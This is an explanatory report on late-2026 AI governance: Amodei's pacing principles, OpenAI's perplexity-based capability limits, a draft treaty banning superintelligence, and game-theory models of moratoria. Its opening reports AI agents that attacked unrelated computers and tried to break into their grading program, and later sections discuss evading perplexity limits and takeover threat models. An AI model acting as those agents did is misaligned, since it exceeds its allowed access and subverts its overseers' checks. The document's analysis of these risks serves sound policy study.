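The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

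He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so, while training and research continue. In the first step of his plan, companies would admit evaluators. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would need government support for some of the second step, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.

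Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, which is a good reason to think that a delay would help technical safety work more now than it would have then. But governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which required better models to study.

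OpenAI's pause was short, and by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what its user wanted, and thought it seemed misaligned. This is one reviewer's impression, but it raises the question of what standard the new model had to meet before OpenAI resumed work.

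### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his essay, which proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Smaller developers would be exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
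2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would admit independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, much as some banks have supervisors working on their premises.
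4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Regulators could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

Rules that cover training and internal use are an important change from rules that cover only products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a product anyone had bought, and a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it.

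Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. Regulators would follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, so that they could not act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so weak. He would still rather give governments the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

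### The waiting period

The fourth principle is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and nobody intervenes in the process or understands it. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it. Anthropic has for years allowed routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data. A waiting period would separate these uses from full self-improvement without requiring regulators to sort thousands of research tasks. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Researchers could use the new model for safety work immediately.

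During the wait, people could study the new model before it influenced the next one. They would also lose less than the full wait, because they could keep working with the previous model. If the new model doubled the speed of research, 60 days of work with the old model would equal 30 days with the new one, so researchers would lose 30 days. If it made research ten times as fast, they would do only six days' worth of work and lose 54. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI was speeding up research the most, which is when people would most need the time.

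Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic has also postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

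Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time each measure would gain. If the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because most of the company's research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they depend on his model of how AI speeds up research. But they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary measures are unlikely to gain much time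 by themselves.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading the second essay. He wants the driver to stop. He asks readers to suppose that, once AI starts improving itself, six more generations of Anthropic's models would reach the level that worries him. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add only 12 weeks.

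Lifland also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He thinks safety will need many years of extra work, while Amodei writes as if far less might be enough, and this difference accounts for most of their disagreement about policy. A series of short delays could make a real difference if alignment is a year or two away, but would mostly postpone the disaster if it is decades away.

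Other critics think the companies are acting in their own interest. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days before the second essay appeared, and that the company had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, about a delay of more than a month. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to resume. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished a large training run and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

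Some delay probably did happen, since Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. How much the delay cost is much less clear. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it lets safety research use the new model immediately and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Evaluators inside the company could check these decisions, but only if they had enough access to see what the researchers are doing.

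Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules written for companies with large legal departments will protect those companies from new competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off.

The charge about competition is partly right. Small firms would be exempt, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would have to pay for audits and tests out of much lower revenue than Anthropic's. The waiting period would probably help competitors, because it restricts companies whose new models are much more capable and gives the rest time to catch up. Amodei's positions on state law and liability are also odd for a company seeking protection, since both would expose Anthropic to stricter rules and more lawsuits. His support for tighter controls on chip exports fits the charge better.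 The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he and OpenAI both back three such bills, which would hold back Chinese competitors as well as any dangers they might create.

### OpenAI's limit and how to measure it

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published one of their own. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI, but proposes two principles for the whole industry. One is a limit, which can change over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds people. The other is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor the models.

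OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the best available basis for the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that later techniques mostly put that intelligence to use.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. For a text of N tokens, let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

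log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. This is the same penalty that developers reduce when they train a language model, averaged over text the model has not seen.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

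OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts them to perplexity.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability at about that level |
|---|---|---|
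| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major new abilities |

He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, set partly by perplexity, until they have a specific ability they now lack, such as a way to monitor models that replaces reading their written reasoning. He warns that AI could help produce a rush of advances in training as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

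A limit like this would take effect before a model was finished, and it would apply whether people or machines had done the research. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Regulators would have to set the limit without knowing what models just short of it could do.

### Why the scores compare badly

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity on that word is 4. Another company's model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/4, so they predict it equally well, but the second model's perplexity is only 2.

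Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple limit on perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy, and they are right about the arithmetic. Evaluators could divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens, which would give the two models in the example the same score.

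Agreeing on the test text is harder. A model trained mostly on software will do well on a sample of code and less well on novels. OpenAI's sample is its own code, which its competitors cannot use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily assemble a shared sample. The body would have to keep the sample secret, because a model trained on it would get a much better score.

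Companies might also try to make their scores worse to stay outside the limit. Larsen and colleagues describe an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. Inspectors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. They would need access to a company's training methods and data to look for those.

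The largest weakness is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself admits that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. OpenAI's data are strong evidence of this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although models became vastly more useful. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. But some of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens, and Ord suspects that the whole graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

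Larsen and colleagues think that further training might already be enough to turn existing models into automated AI researchers. Like Bostrom, they worry that better methods would accumulate during a delay, and they add that someone might steal those methods. They still support the proposal because it would set a common limit that developers could later extend. Their support is reasonable as long as nobody treats the limit on perplexity as sufficient.

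### How much should people hand over?

Under Amodei's fifth principle, developers could train a model of any capability as long as its safety and security kept up. OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, would limit how far AI exceeds people even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because OpenAI doubts that alignment alone would keep people in control. Altman says monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the near term, but society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

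People have good reasons to keep the power to choose, even if a superintelligence is aligned. Their only evidence that its aims were still the right ones would be the system's own reports. Alignment also doesn't settle whose wishes the system should follow when people disagree. These reasons do not show where this limit should be, and someone who trusted the system could call the limit wasteful. If the system reliably pursued what people want and was far better than they are at medicine or economics, then overruling it, or refusing to build it, would lead to avoidable deaths.

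Altman would let the limit rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. The education blogger Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's essay, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that the proposal commits the company to very little so far, since it gives no number for the first threshold and no rule for raising later ones. Perplexity cannot be used to set a limit relative to people either, because a brilliant doctor would probably be terrible at guessing the next token in OpenAI's code, and we could not tell from that how far the model surpassed the doctor.

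It is also unclear who would decide. In 2023 OpenAI wanted people around the world to set the bounds democratically, but said it did not yet know how. The 2026 proposal starts with standards that developers agree on among themselves. They understand the technology best, but they also profit from a lenient limit.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's essay also commits the company to not building superintelligence if doing so would mean giving up human control of the future, and urges every frontier company to promise the same. This goes much further than OpenAI's position in 2023, when it presented the difficulty of stopping superintelligence as a reason to build it. But if OpenAI was right then that others would go ahead, people could still lose control to another developer's system even if OpenAI kept its promise. The promise would protect people only if it also bound every other developer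 capable of building superintelligence.

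## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Governments could use a treaty to bind AI companies in different countries, which no company can do through its own promises. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky assessed it in 2012. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped work on more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The draft starts from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares.

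### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

The book claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers do not write a model's aims. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what it is aiming at or to give it a chosen aim.
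2. Training a model to finish long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, because persistence gets results.
3. The goals it acquires will differ from the ones its developers wanted.
4. A superintelligence pursuing those goals would kill people, either to stop them building a rival or as a side effect of using what they need to live.
5. People would lose the conflict and get no second attempt. Safety methods that worked on weaker models would face their first real test on a system that could defeat everyone.

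Few researchers dispute the account of training, but critics dispute the rest of the argument. Drexler argued that developers can train a system to finish a limited job with limited resources, so it need not pursue goals of its own. The claim that the goals will be wrong relies partly on a comparison with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. Critics reply that developers can choose the training data, test a model along the way and retrain it, none of which evolution could do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would lose to an AI system, because people can withhold money and access from it. Amodei thinks researchers can learn enough from weaker models to make the risk very small.

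The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the claim that training can produce behavior nobody wanted, but it does not show that developers will be unable to correct it. Barrett and colleagues also applied their method for assessing understanding to the book's argument. They found that when uncertainty is this high, a case may have to rest on theory rather than on the kind of measurements that can support a case for an ordinary product.

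A reader can doubt each step and still find the conclusion alarming. Suppose someone accepts the account of training and gives each of the other four steps an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right. The chance that all four are right is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Scher and colleagues need much less than that. They cite many experts who put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent, and they consider even that unacceptable, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. The comparison is a good argument for strict rules but a weaker one for a halt lasting decades, which would also lead to deaths, as Bostrom's calculations show.

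### Limits on training, chips and research

The treaty would limit the computing used to train a model. Its ban starts at a thousandth of the cap that Aguirre proposed.

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
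| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The last rule exists because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download some of these, so no government could recall them. People could keep using them but could not improve them much.

Under the draft treaty, anyone who owned chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a registered, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. That many chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors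 certified its destruction.

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Better training methods would weaken these limits, as they would Aguirre's. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

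### Which narrow systems would survive

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and the computing limits would allow much of it. AlphaFold 2's developers trained it on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Those chips could have performed at most about 7 × 10^21 operations in that time, and Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 implies a much lower figure. A laboratory could repeat the training on 16 H100s in under two weeks without anyone's approval.

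| System | Training computing | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, protein predictor | Under 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| ESM3, protein designer | Just over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited without an exemption |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese language model | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Leading models of early 2025 | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Prohibited |

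If computing has grown as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the largest training runs of late 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit.

The treaty's limits depend on how much computing a system uses, however narrow its abilities. ESM3, a 2024 system that designs proteins, is an example. Like AlphaFold, it can't write a letter, but its largest version used slightly more computing than the limits allow. The technical body could exempt systems like this, along with self-driving cars and medical technology, so whether large narrow systems were allowed would depend on how freely it granted exemptions.

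The research limits could also affect work on narrow AI. A faster way to train a protein predictor may also speed up training a language model, so a biologist who discovered such a method might not be allowed to publish it.

### What happens to states that refuse

Members could buy AI chips from one another under supervision but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. If a country outside the treaty still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

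One member could attack by itself if it had credible evidence of a threat. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council would review the attack afterwards. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and others could still attack it if it resumed the work.

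Countries have used force this way before. A cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A threat to bomb data centres in Russia or China would be much harder to believe, and carrying it out could start a nuclear war. Force might therefore deter smaller countries, but the treaty would still depend on the largest ones wanting it to work.

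### What chips and data centres reveal

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips working together, and a site that holds them is hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and heat of such a site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a data centre.

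Sales records would help track chips, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Chips that have already disappeared are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With 1,000 of them, a secret project could pass the treaty's 10^24 limit in 12 days. With 10,000, it could match the largest training runs of early 2025 in about four months.

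In a registered data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Chips usually exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run one, so inspectors could connect them with cables too slow for training. They could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see if the results matched. Slow cables may become a less reliable safeguard, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to run the model and produce attempts at tasks. Chips could eventually report their own use, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a government.

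The draft treaty would use many methods at once to detect cheating, including satellites, interviews, and asylum for whistleblowers. If five independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a careful government would try to defeat all five together.

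The draft also has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A country that suspected cheating could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries, would have to approve it unanimously. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have to either tolerate it or take much more drastic action.

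### Ten years of cheaper training

According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. After ten years it would have fallen by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need

10^26 ÷ 59,049 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is well under the 10^22 at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could finish the training in about 30 hours, and one could finish it in about three weeks. The compute needed to train the model would fall below the ban's threshold after a little over four years. To keep the same protection by lowering the chip limit instead, governments would have to cut it from 16 H100s to less than one within three years.

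The research limits are meant to prevent this. If they slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the same model would still need about 7 × 10^24 FLOP after ten years and would remain illegal. Nobody knows how much the limits would slow improvement. Banning large training runs would help, because researchers could no longer test new methods at full scale. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, saved nearly two years' worth of computing by itself.

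Existing models may be a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. By late 2026, agents were doing a large share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. A treaty that stopped training but did not restrict the use of these models might leave agents free to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that such models would require controls on use as well as training, which would be more invasive. Their draft would therefore need much stronger rules now than when they published it.

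### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

A common objection to any such treaty is that each country gains by continuing while the other stops. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

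The game has two countries, and each either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so a country that loses everything by coming second gets 0. A catastrophe costs both countries C. If the winner paused, there is no catastrophe. If it raced, a safe result has probability s, which the researchers set at 85 per cent. A country's expected payoff is

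P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

where s₁ is the chance of a safe result if the country wins and s₂ is the chance if its rival does. Racing is riskier but improves the chance of winning. How much it does so depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If two equally capable countries, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races wins about 82 per cent of the time. If each thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, C is 5. When both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. A country that broke the pause would expect only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The table gives one country's payoffs.

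| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **Race** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. For these two countries, this holds when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both would gain from a joint pause. Above 8.86, pausing is always better.

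In general, a country will keep a mutual pause if

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q ÷ (1 − s) − 1

where q is its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The country that is behind has a stronger rival, so it needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time, the leader would keep a mutual pause at any value of C, but the country behind would keep it only if C was at least 3.56. Sharing the benefits makes a pause easier. With equal countries, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 1.59 to 0.81.

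These formulas also show how good verification has to be. With equal countries and C at 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do the same. With C at 5, about 20 per cent is enough. Frightened governments could therefore accept imperfect inspections, while governments that were only slightly worried would need very good ones.

The result depends heavily on what "pause" means. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and it gets the full value of a safe superintelligence however long that takes. A treaty lasting decades would offer today's leaders much less. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the risk, and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk if the racer wins. If leaders put that risk at 5 per cent, the lower threshold for equal countries would rise from 1.59 to 2.93. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications,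 including a single round of play and only two countries. They expect that adding countries would make a moratorium harder.

In practice, leaders' decisions depend on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI would cause extinction, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since. This evidence shows concern, but not whether any leader would give up a lead. The paper proves that a moratorium could serve both countries' interests but leaves open whether one would now.

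### Power, benefits and national interests

The treaty would give two governments power over what everyone else may compute, and the two could agree to amend it without a vote by other members. Governments would also monitor researchers, which could easily turn into persecution in countries with weak courts. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence first, and one to ten people could control it. They would limit abuse by keeping the treaty's powers narrow and making their use public. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is distant or impossible, Narayanan's warning about needlessly concentrating power also applies to the treaty.

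Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful AI, though people would keep today's models and most narrow systems. A short halt during which AI systems did the safety research would forgo less, but they argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. There could be a level in between, but nobody has shown where it is. They also think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a great deal and still be too short. They would want years of success on alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work before lifting the restrictions.

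The United States would give up its lead, which is probably the hardest term to get accepted in Washington. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. China would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence, and could normally buy foreign AI chips under supervision. In return, it would admit American inspectors and give up any chance of taking the lead.

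American chip policy is moving the other way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, and China objected. Days later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls help preserve the American lead, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, which would be harder for inspectors to monitor than a few foreign suppliers.

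### Where the talks stand

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met three times in 2026, agreed in September to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Their use of the term therefore does not mean that the dialogue is about systems beyond human ability.

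On 10 November Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

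The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions AI makes and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This would matter a great deal in a crisis, but it would not limit how capable either country's AI becomes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says that disputes over chips and export controls remained and that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

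Scher and colleagues describe one way their treaty could develop in stages. The countries would begin with joint declarations and early research on verification, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The 2026 talks have produced parts of the early stages, but neither government has announced a plan to give notice of training runs or publicly proposed a ban on them.

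Other proposals, including OpenAI's 2023 plan for an international agency and Amodei's plan for pacing, would let companies continue under supervision. The Multinational AGI Consortium, also proposed in 2023, would give a single international project the sole right to develop advanced AI. This would end the race between countries, but Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to align such a system. A joint project would solve that problem only if its members waited until they could show the system was safe, as the treaty also requires.

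## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the 2026 bill to ban it

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need American support, and some Americans already want a ban at home. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it. The statement is one sentence long and leaves its main terms undefined, which made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. A criminal law must be more precise, because companies have to know in advance what they are forbidden to build.

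### The statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad agreement among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a definition at least as demanding as Bostrom's. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Early supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

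Signatories did not have to oppose AI in general or agree on what was wrong with superintelligence. The introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, threats to national security and possible extinction. Scientific agreement that the technology was safe might satisfy someone who worries only about extinction, but it might not satisfy someone who worries about losing their livelihood, because a safe superintelligence could still do their job. The second condition gives that person a reason to sign too.

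### Who could certify a scientific consensus?

The statement's first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be safe, not just that it could be. They must therefore predict how people will behave as well as judge the technology. Scientists could agree that a method of control works and still doubt that a company racing its rivals would use it properly.

The statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists agree. A survey is one option, but the result would depend on whom the organisers invited. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that want to build superintelligence. Governments could instead appoint an international panel, like the one that assesses research on climate change. Unlike climate scientists, who have long temperature records to study, its members would have to judge something nobody had built.

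Even a very large majority might not be enough. Suppose 95 per cent of experts put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, and the other 5 per cent put it at 50 per cent. The average of all the experts' estimates is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50, or about 3.5 per cent, which is an enormous risk of extinction even though most people would call that level of agreement a consensus. Whoever certified the consensus would therefore have to consider how much danger the dissenters saw, and why, as well as how many there were.

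The prohibition would also rule out the most direct test, building a superintelligence and seeing what happens. Scientists would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. If a theory correctly predicted how each new generation of models would behave, agreement might gradually spread. But people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think success with weaker models is a poor guide to superintelligence might never agree. If there were enough of them, the prohibition would in effect be permanent.

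### What would count as public consent?

The second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, for example because it would make its owners too powerful.

thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. This is good evidence that few Americans like the present arrangement, but weaker evidence that they want a lasting ban. A person who hopes for superintelligence in five years, once it is safe, could agree with the statement, and so could a person who never wants it.

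The poll also can't show how close the public is to consenting. If "strong" support means two-thirds, almost half of the 64 per cent would have to change their minds, even if everyone else already wanted superintelligence, which the 5 per cent figure makes very unlikely. Many of the 64 per cent might do so if scientists reached a consensus, because the statement they agreed with allows for that.

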